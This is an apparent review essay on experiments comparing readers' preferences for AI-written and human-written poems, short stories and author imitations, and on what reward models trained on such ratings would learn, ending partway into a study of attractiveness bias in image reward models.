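If regular form helps AI poems win, their advantage should be larger against free verse than against human poems that rhyme. An experiment with Czech poetry offers a rough test. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.5 the first part of a published poem and asked for another stanza. They used 16 of these AI stanzas and the stanzas the poets had written next. Each of 126 Czech speakers judged 16 stanzas and never saw both versions of the same one.

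The poems were either contemporary poems, mostly in free verse, or nonsense verse, which often rhymes. The readers identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time and liked the AI stanzas more (2.0 versus 1.4 on a five-point scale).

| Average rating | Contemporary: AI | Contemporary: human | Nonsense: AI | Nonsense: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes | 1.08 | 0.31 | 1.54 | 1.53 |
| Makes sense | 2.49 | 1.61 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
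| Imaginative | 2.30 | 1.78 | 2.10 | 2.25 |

The AI and original stanzas scored about the same for the nonsense poems. The AI stanzas scored higher for the contemporary poems, where GPT-4.5 had added rhyme and a clearer meaning. One of these originals is a free-verse poem about two old acquaintances who meet in a jellyfish museum. GPT-4.5 continued it in rhyme, with a stock romantic image of time stopping when two people's eyes meet.

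Rhyme and clarity rose together, so this experiment can't separate them. The design may also have put the human poems at a disadvantage, because Marklová and colleagues gave readers only the extract, and a stanza from the middle of a free-verse poem can depend on what came before it.

AI and human poems don't differ in form when both are Japanese haiku, because both have to follow the same short, unrhymed pattern. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) showed 144 students at Japanese universities a mix of haiku by six language models and 12 prize-winning haiku by humans. The students were at chance when guessing whether a human or an AI wrote the haiku by GPT-5 (49.3% correct) and Gemini 2.5 (50.3%). They gave the AI and human haiku largely similar ratings, with no sign of the wide gap that Porter and Machery found.

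That result would be expected if regular form gives AI poems much of their usual advantage. But contest haiku written for today's readers are also easier to read than Chaucer or Eliot, which would narrow the gap too. The researchers had also excluded AI haiku that broke the rules of the form.

Two other tests suggest that some background in literature doesn't make it easy to tell AI poems from human ones. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates labelled as human 54% of poems by established poets and 52% of poems by a model that had been through a long poetry workshop. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 judges who knew English poetry did worse, labelling 54% of the AI poems as human but only 42.5% of the human ones.

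### What a reward model could learn from these ratings

A reward model trained on ratings like Porter and Machery's could predict many of them from a poem's form, without using its meaning. Suppose developers pair each AI poem with each human poem, and raters pick the AI poem 70% of the time (an invented figure) because it is easier to understand. By Davis's counts, only the AI poem has one of the regular rhymed forms in about 77% of these pairs, and only the human poem does in about 1.5%.

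Even if raters didn't care about form, they would choose the poem with the regular form in about 69% of the pairs in which the forms differ. A reward model that used only form would therefore predict those choices almost as well as one that used whether each poem came from AI. The form-only model would give regular rhymed poems a reward 0.81 higher than others.

Preference training could then amplify this modest gap. With the KL coefficient again at 0.1, the odds of a regular rhymed poem would rise about 3,300-fold. If 10% of a generator's poems were of this kind before training, more than 99% would be afterward.

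Real reward models read the whole text and could learn to recognize clarity too. But in these poems, regular metre, rhyme and plain wording nearly always occur together, so the ratings give little reason to credit one feature over another. Tinbergen's method of changing one feature at a time would help. Researchers could have raters compare a plain rhymed poem with an unrhymed version, or a difficult sonnet with a difficult poem in free verse.

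What a reward model learns also depends on who the raters are. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five people majoring in Korean literature ranked sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human poetry. Each set had a human poem, a default GPT-5.2 poem, and a GPT-5.2 poem from a refined process. First place earned two points and second place earned one. The human poems averaged 48.8 points per judge, the refined ones 45.0, and the default ones 26.2.

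These judges ranked naturalness rather than enjoyment. Still, a reward model fitted to their rankings would push a generator away from the default style that participants in the American study seemed to like.

### Whether preference training produced the style

Porter and Machery took every AI poem from the finished ChatGPT-3.5, so their experiments can't show whether ChatGPT writes this way because raters rewarded it. The style might also come from the poems in its original training data or from the example answers that developers used to teach it to follow instructions. Separating these causes requires poems from the same model at each stage of training, starting with the base model, which has only learned to predict text.

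Older studies show that AI poems can have regular form without preference training. Marklová and colleagues summarize a 2018 study in which Lau and colleagues tested Deep-speare, a system built to model metre and rhyme. Its poems did better than human ones on rhyme and metre, and worse on readability and emotion.

Several experiments then used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with no preference training. Readers in these experiments, including a 2021 study by Köbis and Mossink, identified the author correctly 50% to 66% of the time and generally rated the human poems higher. In a 2022 experiment in German by Gunser and colleagues, readers also found GPT-2's continuations of poems less well written and less interesting than the human ones. In a 2023 study by Hitsuwari and colleagues, readers couldn't tell human haiku from AI haiku, and gave the highest beauty ratings to AI haiku that a person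 had helped produce.

Readers' preferences had reversed by the time of ChatGPT-3.5. Preference training was one change, but the models had also become much larger and more fluent, and the human poems were different.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, made the kind of comparison that is missing here, between the Llama 3.1 base model and several versions with further training. In a small contest, human judges rated the base model's poems the most original in every case. Further training seemed to make the poems more pleasant but less original. This supports the idea that later training moves poems towards easy appeal, although it doesn't show that the same thing happened to ChatGPT-3.5, or that rhyme was part of it.

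For most of these versions, "further training" included learning from example answers as well as preference training. West and Potts separated the two stages in a simpler task, asking the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models came closest to choosing evenly. Training on example answers made the models favour 7, and the versions that also had preference training favoured it more strongly.

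## Short stories that readers enjoy more and call more sentimental

The poetry experiments measured how much readers liked AI writing, but the same writing often strikes people as generic and hollow. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) try to explain both reactions by arguing that language models produce kitsch, which looks like art but aims at wide appeal. To test this, they asked readers which of two short stories they enjoyed more and which was kitschier.

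### How training might produce kitsch

Painters and art dealers in Munich began using the word "kitsch" around 1870 for cheap artistic goods. Klinge and colleagues take their definition from Tomas Kulka's 1996 book *Kitsch and Art*, which sets out three criteria:

- Kitsch depicts a subject that sets off stock emotions, meaning feelings most people share and can call up without reflection, such as love, family affection or nostalgia.
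- The audience can recognize the subject instantly and without effort. The work therefore has to be competent, but also conventional, because an unfamiliar style would get in the way.
- The work adds little to what people already feel about its subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet brings back a happy trip to Paris, but it is worthless to someone with no attachment to the city.

Klinge and colleagues trace each of these to the way language models work. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human text. This makes its prose grammatical and coherent, and favours common phrases and themes. Broad emotions appear more often in the training text than any particular complicated one, so they should be more common in the model's stories too. Preference training then rewards whatever most raters like. On artistic value, they argue that a model that samples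 words has nothing of its own to communicate.

The argument about preference training is the most convincing part. A model that sampled faithfully from its predictions would write unusual sentences about as often as people do, so pretraining alone should reproduce the human range, and something else must narrow it. Klinge and colleagues mention sampling methods that discard unlikely words. Preference training can also narrow the range by making the most popular outputs far more common. The experiment doesn't test the claim about artistic value.

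### Ten prize-winning stories and ten by GPT-4o

The human originals were ten winning entries from a flash fiction competition, each about 500 words long. The researchers chose stories that ranged from less to more kitschy. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, summarize each story's premise in fewer than 20 words. GPT-4o then wrote a new story from each premise alone.

One of the human stories follows Tom, who drinks alone on a park bench. He remembers being drunk in a playground and screaming his daughter's name while other parents hurried their children away. In GPT-4o's version, a father called Sam sits in the dark with a whiskey bottle and his dead daughter's stuffed lion. She was five, with "golden curls", and a car hit her while he lay on the couch. At the end, Sam hopes to honour her memory by changing himself.

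In a pilot study with 60 participants, about half of the votes (50.7%) named the AI story as the kitschier of the pair, but participants meant different things by the word. Those who took it to mean sentimental or easy to read usually picked the AI story, while those who took it to mean badly written or quirky usually picked the human one.

In the main study, 101 participants therefore first chose one of four definitions. They then cast 505 votes on pairs of stories without being told where either story came from. They found the AI story more enjoyable in 67% of the votes, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.71.

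| Chosen definition of kitsch | Participants | Votes naming the AI story as kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more when the human story was kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more when the AI story was kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

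The choice of definition strongly affected which story people called kitsch but had little effect on which one they enjoyed. In every group, the AI story received about 60% to 72% of the enjoyment votes. A reward model trained on those votes would learn that the AI stories were popular, but not that many of the same readers also found them sentimental.

It is less clear whether readers enjoyed the AI stories because they were sentimental. In the group that defined kitsch as emotional charge, readers enjoyed the AI story more often when they also named it as the kitschier one (63.8% against 50.0%). But only 26 of that group's votes named the human story as kitschier, and a simple test on the vote counts shows that a gap at least this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Klinge and colleagues report much stronger significance from a regression that also accounts for differences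 among readers and story pairs.

### Enjoyment and ease of reading

Readers may also like these stories because they are easy to take in. Klinge and colleagues cite Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman's 2004 version of processing fluency theory, in which liking keeps rising as something gets easier to take in. In experiments, people preferred familiar symbols, typical members of a category, shapes with clear outlines, and objects seen from their usual angle. A familiar plot and stock imagery would have a similar effect in a story. An original style slows readers down, so on this theory they should like the story less, even where the style makes it better.

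The readers who defined kitsch as ease gave the result that best fits the theory. They enjoyed the AI story more in 80% of votes when they thought it was the kitschier one, and in 52% when they thought the human story was.

These percentages are 13 of 25 votes and 48 of 60, all from 17 people. If we treat the votes as independent, the real difference could plausibly be from about 6 to 50 percentage points.

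A bigger problem is that the definition given to participants described a kitschy story as "skillfully written and pleasant to read". Anyone who applied that definition would tend to enjoy the kitschier story, whatever effect ease had. The reverse probably happened in the "bad art" group, whose definition mentioned stories that are "not fun to read".

Even at face value, ease explains only part of the AI stories' advantage. If only ease mattered, the AI story would have lost whenever readers found the human one easier, but it still won 52% of those votes. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this rate and the rate when readers found the AI story easier fit an advantage of 0.65 for whichever story is easier and a separate advantage of 0.73 for the AI story. With ease equal, the AI story would win about 68% of the time, compared with the 72% it won in this group. Ease may contribute more than this,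 since participants only said which story was kitschier, not by how much.

A reader's taste for easy stories may also vary. Klinge and colleagues describe a model by Ortlieb and Carbon in which people want kitsch more when they feel vulnerable and look down on it when they feel secure. If so, the same rater could make different choices on different days, and a reward model would learn a mixture of both preferences.

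### Whether the comparison was fair

The method may have made the AI stories more sentimental. The premise extracted from the story about Tom mentions a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss", so GPT-4o started from a sentence that already named the emotions. A competent human writer given the same sentence might also have written a sentimental story. Having people write from the same ten premises would test this.

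Length partly explained the popularity of the Reddit summaries, but it is unlikely to explain that of the AI stories, because the prompt capped them at 450 words, somewhat below the typical length of the human stories. However, participants knew from the start that the survey was about kitsch and saw the two stories side by side, which probably made differences in sentiment more noticeable.

All the AI stories came from one model, and all the stories were very short and in English. A 500-word story has to build up a feeling faster than a novel does, which may favour stock emotions. Klinge and colleagues expect clear results to be harder to get with longer texts.

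Klinge and colleagues had no base-model stories for comparison. As with the ChatGPT poems, we therefore can't tell whether the sentimentality comes from pretraining, the premises or later training. West and Potts's small poetry contest suggests that it comes from later training, but nobody has shown this for these stories.

### Other readers and other human writers

A larger experiment also found that readers favoured AI stories. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told participants that a human or an AI had written their story, sometimes falsely. The AI stories received higher average ratings for quality and engagement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings,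 Study Finds*. The advantage was modest, at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). In an earlier version of the study, *Bot or not*, which had 1,498 participants in this experiment, readers also found the AI stories more absorbing.

There were only three stories on each side, and as with the ten rated poems, the large number of readers can't make up for so few texts.

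PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes an informal blind test with more accomplished writers. In it, 964 people voted on eight stories, some by published fantasy authors and the rest by AI. An AI story ranked first, and the AI stories had a higher average rating.

Other experiments have found an advantage for human stories or little difference. Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, compared narratives by ChatGPT (GPT-4) with human ones from social science research and interventions. They measured how absorbed readers felt in a story's world (transportation) and how much they found fault with the story while reading (counterarguing). *Your next favorite story won't be written by AI*, their article about the same work for general readers, reports that the more than 2,000 participants generally found the human stories more absorbing.

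The results of the individual experiments are weaker than that summary suggests. Chu and Liu report in their abstract that the AI story was less transporting in only one of the three experiments and about equal in the other two. Readers argued with the AI story less in two experiments and about equally in the third. The results are mixed, with the human stories somewhat more absorbing and the AI stories somewhat more plausible.

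*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) used 200 stories rather than a handful. German students and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote them in response to 100 prompts for an entertaining story. Each of 380 readers read one story, and the survey didn't mention AI until the end.

| Average rating out of 7 | Student stories | ChatGPT stories |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 4.90 | 4.65 |
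| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation (for example, finding the text thought-provoking) | 3.59 | 3.59 |

Readers found the students' stories slightly more absorbing but enjoyed the two kinds equally. So the result depends on what readers are asked, and a reward model's training data usually contains only an overall choice between two outputs. The skill of the human writers doesn't explain the pattern across these studies, since GPT-4o beat prize-winning stories while GPT-3.5 couldn't clearly beat students. The models and prompts also differed. Appel and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

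Appel and colleagues measured the stories' emotional tone by counting emotion words. Positive emotion words made up 5.46% of the ChatGPT stories and 3.60% of the students' stories, while negative emotion words were about equally common in both. The difference in positive words is about one standard deviation, so the average ChatGPT story was cheerful by human standards but still well within the human range. This falls short of exaggeration in the strict sense. Stories with more positive words were not noticeably more absorbing.

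First-person pronouns such as "I" and "my" made up 2.81% of the words in the students' stories and 0.21% in ChatGPT's. Statistically, the students' greater use of personal pronouns of all kinds accounted for most of their advantage in transportation. The researchers suggest that pronouns help readers take a character's point of view. They didn't rewrite the same stories with different pronouns, so something else that goes along with first-person narration could be responsible.

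### When readers know who wrote it

Labels saying who wrote a story have had a more consistent effect than the stories themselves. In the Villanova experiment, readers rated a story higher if they thought a person had written it. Il Foglio reports a 3% increase for the AI stories, and The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that AI stories labelled as human work got the highest ratings. Chu and Liu's participants were less absorbed by stories labelled as AI work and argued with them more, regardless of who had written the stories. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people judged identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped with it.

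Readers seem to need the label for this, because they are poor at detecting AI stories. In two further Villanova experiments, 905 people read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. They chose correctly about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Their accuracy improved with familiarity with AI, but not with familiarity with fiction.

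Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured how much labels can change a choice between two texts. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the incident in the same styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose the version that better matched each style.

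| Labels shown | People choosing the AI version | AI judges choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people slightly favoured the AI version, by a reward gap of about 0.21. Labelling one version as human and the other as AI shifted the gap by about 0.28 towards the "human" one, enough to cancel the AI version's advantage. For the AI judges, the labels shifted the gap by about 0.72. The labels' effect on AI judges matters for training because developers also use language models to judge and select outputs.

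The participants judged how well the texts matched a style, not how much they enjoyed them. The human label also named Queneau, so his reputation may have influenced them. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" on AI judges, but not on people, and found a similar bias.

People may also state a stronger preference for human authors than their behavior shows. In an experiment described in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025), most participants spent as much time and money on a story labeled as AI-written as on one labeled as human-written. A reward model trained on ratings could therefore score the same label differently from one trained on reading time.

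Il Foglio calls the preference for human authors an aesthetic prejudice. If so, hiding the author from raters removes a source of error. But a reader may reasonably care that a person lived through the events behind a story, or meant what they wrote. Weisberg herself argues that writing has purposes beyond the finished product, including self-expression and reflection.

Blind comparisons can't record that concern, because a rater who doesn't know who wrote a story can respond only to the text or to a guess about its author. In most preference data, a model wrote both outputs, so a preference for human authors wouldn't favor either one. A reward model trained on these comparisons can therefore score an AI story above a human one even if every rater would rather read a person's work.

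Showing raters the correct authorship labels wouldn't solve the problem. The reward model normally receives only the text, so it would attribute the labels' effect to whatever features distinguish human writing from AI writing. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, correct labels turned a small advantage for GPT-4 into a slight one for Queneau, although the texts were the same. Preference training on such choices would push a generator to imitate human writing, even though the raters wanted a person to have written the story.

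## Imitations of known authors, judged by trained writers and general readers

Most participants in the poem and story experiments had no training in literature. Trained readers may prefer different writing, in which case what a reward model learns depends on who rates the texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested this by having trained writers and general readers judge the same excerpts.

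### Fifty authors and two kinds of AI imitation

The researchers chose 50 admired authors, from Virginia Woolf to Han Kang, and recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate them in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage to recreate. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt.

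The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the books of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each author. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe each one, and trained the model to write the excerpt from its description. They left out of the training data the passage the model would later have to recreate. Each fine-tuned model then wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human imitations of that author, for another 90 pairs.

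The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts blind. The writers never judged their own excerpts. In some comparisons, the judges chose the better-written excerpt, and in others the one closer in style to the author's real passage. They made 10,920 judgements in total.

The human originals in this experiment are imitations by writers in training, so the results don't show that anyone prefers AI to Han Kang. A good writer may also write less well in somebody else's voice.

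### Reading the odds ratios

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, with values above 1 favouring the AI. On writing quality, the ratio for the prompted models was 0.13 among trained writers and 1.82 among general readers. For the fine-tuned models, it was 1.87 and 5.42, respectively.

These figures are easy to misread, because each one divides the odds of picking the AI excerpt by the odds of picking the human excerpt. If the AI's win rate is w, the first odds are w/(1 − w) and the second are (1 − w)/w. Dividing them squares the usual odds:

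OR = (w/(1 − w))², so w = √OR / (1 + √OR).

A ratio of 1.87 is therefore a win rate of about 58%, not the 65% that ordinary odds of 1.87 to 1 would imply. Likewise, a ratio of 0.13 means that trained writers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, not 12%. The paper describes their preference for human writing as six- to eightfold, but they chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one.

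The table shows the quality results as win rates and Bradley-Terry reward gaps. The last row pools the two groups and counts every judgement equally.

| Readers | Prompted AI: win rate | Reward gap | Fine-tuned AI: win rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | −0.98 | 58% | 0.31 |
| General readers | 57% | 0.30 | 70% | 0.84 |
| Pooled | 53% | 0.13 | 68% | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning improved the match to the author's style even more. Trained writers picked the prompted AI excerpt as the closer imitation 29% of the time and the fine-tuned one 74%. General readers picked them 51% and 80% of the time.

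The fine-tuned results come from only 30 AI excerpts, and the win rate on quality ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93% for Cheryl Strayed. The paper's error margins account for differences among readers but not among excerpts, so they are probably too narrow for claims about fine-tuned models in general. GPT-4o also corrected the grammar and awkward phrasing of the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. The human excerpts don't seem to have been corrected in this way.

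### What a reward model would learn from each group

A reward model trained on the trained writers' choices would score the prompted AI excerpts well below the human ones, while one trained on the general readers' choices would score them slightly above. Pooling the two groups' choices gives the AI a small advantage, because trained writers made only 450 of the 3,300 quality judgements on these pairs. Weighting each of the 544 people equally would raise the AI's win rate to about 56%. The AI and human excerpts would tie if trained writers made about a quarter of the judgements.

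Preference training would then magnify the difference between the groups. Suppose a generator can write in either the prompted style or the human one, and the KL coefficient is 0.1, as in the earlier examples. Training on the pooled ratings would multiply the odds of the prompted style by almost 4, while training on the trained writers' ratings alone would divide those odds by about 18,000.

Most training comparisons are between two AI outputs, so how each group ranks the models also matters. Against human excerpts, trained writers chose Claude's 43% of the time and GPT-4o's only 19%, while general readers chose Claude's 60% of the time and GPT-4o's 62%. If these rates carry over to a direct comparison, trained writers would prefer Claude's excerpt to GPT-4o's about 76% of the time. Pooling both groups would lower that to about 51%, so the training data would show almost none of the trained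 writers' preference.

General readers also disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, ranged from 0.08 to 0.26 among general readers and from 0.41 to 0.67 among trained writers. At a kappa of 0.1, two general readers would pick the same excerpt about 55% of the time.

A reward model can still learn from readers' judgements when the readers disagree. Over thousands of judgements, individual disagreements tend to cancel out, leaving a slight shared preference. But the scores don't show whether readers had weak preferences or strong, opposing ones.

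The way developers combine votes also affects what a reward model learns. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI in 82.7% of cases, and fine-tuned AI to human writing in 62%. These figures are close to what majority votes among three readers would produce if individual readers had those preferences 73% and 58% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority votes would learn a gap of about 1.56 in favour of the human excerpts over the prompted ones, compared with 0.98 if it were trained on the individual votes.

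### Clichés and detectability

Fine-tuning also made the AI excerpts much harder for software to detect. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one of 30), and none of the human ones.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt with a high AI-detector score. Since the detector separated prompted AI writing from human writing almost perfectly, this finding nearly repeats that the writers preferred the human excerpts. It would be more useful to know which features of the text account for that preference.

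The researchers tested the role of clichés with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers independently judged which of these were clichés. Cliché density was the percentage of an excerpt's words in phrases that both accepted. The researchers then estimated how strongly cliché density predicted the detector score and, after accounting for that score, readers' choices.

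Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detector scores and trained writers' choices. Together with two other measured features, it accounted for 25.4%, leaving about three-quarters unexplained. The analysis is correlational, so removing clichés from some excerpts and repeating the comparisons would better test whether they affect the choices.

After fine-tuning, the share of the detector effect due to clichés fell to 1.3%, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removed the AI style rather than hiding it. The fall in detection supports that conclusion, but the 1.3% adds little because the detector flagged only one fine-tuned excerpt, leaving hardly any effect for clichés to explain.

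In UMSI's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon says the trained writers disliked over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and "a smoothness that did not feel earned". General readers tended to give more weight to clarity and flow.

In a scene by the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte, a man called Kant comes out as gay by email and gets disappointingly mild replies. Prompted GPT-4o compared the following weeks to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle" and ended by explaining what those weeks meant. All three trained readers preferred the human imitation, and two of them singled out the noodle comparison. The fine-tuned model's version summed up the replies as a "turbocharged Like button", and all three readers preferred it to the same human imitation.

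### Dislike of the writing or dislike of AI

The trained writers' complaints suggest that prompted models produce features that experts dislike and general readers tolerate or even enjoy. But the experts may also have recognized the style as AI, marked it down for that reason, and found fault with the metaphors afterwards. A reward model trained on their choices would learn something about good writing if they disliked the features themselves, but if they were reacting to the style as AI, it would learn to penalize any sign of AI, including harmless ones.

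The results for individual models favour the first explanation. The detector flagged nearly all the prompted excerpts as AI-generated, yet trained writers chose Claude's more than twice as often as GPT-4o's or Gemini's. If the writers were marking down AI text in general, all three models should have suffered about equally, unless Claude's style was harder to recognize.

The correlation between trained writers' judgements of quality and of style also fits both explanations. It was strong (0.64) in the prompted comparisons and fell to 0.39 after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that writers noticed something AI-like in the style and thought less of the quality as a result. But a bad metaphor could also make an excerpt both worse written and less like Junot Díaz's work.

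People who know AI writing well can recognize it. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, published in 2025 and presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wang, Xing and colleagues had 19 language technology researchers and students try to tell human text from AI text in their native languages. The texts covered nine languages and included news, essays and encyclopedia articles. The annotators usually saw a human and an AI text side by side, and they were right 87.6% of the time on average, but they did no better than chance on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Human texts tended to have more specific names, numbers and dates, while AI texts were more formulaic and more uniformly neutral or positive.

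Ten of these annotators then chose the text they liked best, and picked the human one only about half the time. They mostly preferred human text where they could reliably identify it. Where they were less accurate, they chose AI text at least two-thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards human authors that appears only when people know which text is human.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Annotators chose among one human text and two AI texts or rejected all three, so picking a text at random would also produce an AI choice two-thirds of the time. The kinds of text also differed. AI essays were easy to detect, but annotators also criticized them for abrupt transitions and lofty phrases with little substance, so the texts that were easier to detect may also have been worse.

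Comparing annotators on the same material avoids some of these problems. In the Russian news set, the annotator who identified every human text preferred the human versions, while two less accurate annotators preferred the AI versions. This pattern is consistent with a recognition penalty, but it comes from only three people.

For a set of emotional questions from the Chinese site Zhihu, most of the annotators preferred the AI answers, partly because some of the human answers were mean-spirited.

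Telling readers that AI wrote a text doesn't always lower its rating by much. In *Know Your Author* (2026), stories labelled as human work averaged 4.72 on an overall evaluation index, those labelled as AI work 4.52, and unlabelled ones 4.37. None of the differences was statistically reliable. With only about 250 readers and two stories, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in ratings caused by the AI label. It also didn't single out trained writers, who may have stronger feelings about AI.

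The evidence better supports a dislike of particular features, and recognition may add to it. Researchers could separate the two by asking trained writers to judge human excerpts with stock metaphors added and AI excerpts with stock metaphors removed.

### Why exaggeration is a poor fit

Fine-tuning GPT-4o removed many of the usual signs of AI writing, and readers liked the results more. General readers chose the prompted model's excerpts over human ones 62% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 70% of the time. Among trained writers, the figure rose from 19% to 58%. If the prompted excerpts had appealed to readers as the red rod does to gull chicks, through cues that training had pushed beyond the human range, removing those cues should have made the excerpts less appealing.

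This counts against a simple supernormal account. General readers may have tolerated stock metaphors without being attracted to them. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to reward the metaphors if they usually came with something readers did like, such as a clear sequence of events.

The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned excerpts covered only 30 of the 50 authors, and no reader compared prompted and fine-tuned excerpts directly. The fine-tuned models also started from the finished GPT-4o, so they may have kept some of its fluency while losing its clichés.

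A fine-tuned model may still exaggerate an author's habits. The fine-tuned imitation of Díaz is full of Spanish slang and jokes, and one trained reader praised it for capturing his "colorful, outrageous style". Comparing how often such features appear in the imitation and in Díaz's books would show whether the model overused them. But fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting an author's actual words, so unlike preference training, it has no built-in tendency to push the model beyond them. Fine-tuning may therefore be a way to correct an exaggerated style as well as to imitate people.

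Ease of reading may explain part of the general readers' preference, since they valued clarity and flow. All raters were asked to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness when judging quality, which encouraged this focus. However, excerpts with higher detector scores had slightly lower scores for reading ease (correlation −0.23). If higher scores mean easier reading, as they usually do, the AI-sounding excerpts had somewhat harder sentences or words. They may have been easy in another way, by spelling out what the reader was supposed to feel.

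### The New York Times quiz and the length of the passage

In March 2026, The New York Times published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson that paired five short human-written passages with AI versions. According to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the AI versions. The human authors were the novelists Hilary Mantel, Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin, the poet Elizabeth Bishop and the astronomer Carl Sagan. More than 86,000 people took the quiz, and 54% preferred the AI writing.

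Unlike the imitation study, the quiz used the famous authors' own words. But a 54% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.16, and the real gap may be smaller. If the 54% are people who chose AI in at least three of the five pairs, readers would have chosen AI in only about 52% of the individual comparisons, assuming all readers and pairs were alike. The participants were also self-selected and judged only five pairs.

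The selection of passages also drew criticism. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) quotes the quiz's explanation that AI chose "an existing piece of strong writing" and wrote its own version. The post objects that some of the human samples aren't especially good and that one is easy to recognize. Claude may have picked passages that it could rewrite well.

Other critics objected to the passages' short length. FlowingData (2026) pointed out that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and expected longer ones to favour human writers. The writer Ben Mauk argued that clarity and simple devices, such as starting successive sentences with the same words, may count for more in a single paragraph than in a longer work. He added that nobody goes to a bookshop to buy a paragraph of McCarthy. The same objection applies to the 450-word excerpts in the imitation study, and Dhillon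 calls coherence over a whole book the bigger challenge.

*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) gives some evidence that length matters. Keen fiction readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. After reading for pleasure, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, too few to rule out chance. When they read closely, they preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons, or 68%.

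A weak story can't explain why the AI translations lost, because the original author had supplied the plot and characters. Readers also showed a clearer preference when they read closely, so attention may matter as much as length. A reward model trained on quick judgements of short passages would learn little about what readers prefer when they read closely or at length.

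## Attractive faces and unattractive art in image reward models

The studies of poems and stories show what readers chose, but the researchers didn't score the texts with a reward model or train a generator on the choices. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traces attractiveness in pictures of faces from the people who compare images, through the reward models, to the generators that developers train against those models.

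The study examined five reward models trained on people's choices between images: PickScore, ImageReward, MPS, and two from the Human Preference Score series, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. Each takes an image and its prompt and outputs a score. Developers also use these scores to compare image generators.

### How people ranked real and generated faces

The study used the answers of 47 people recruited online. Each ranked 20 sets of four faces and rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs from the CelebA-HQ dataset. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference".

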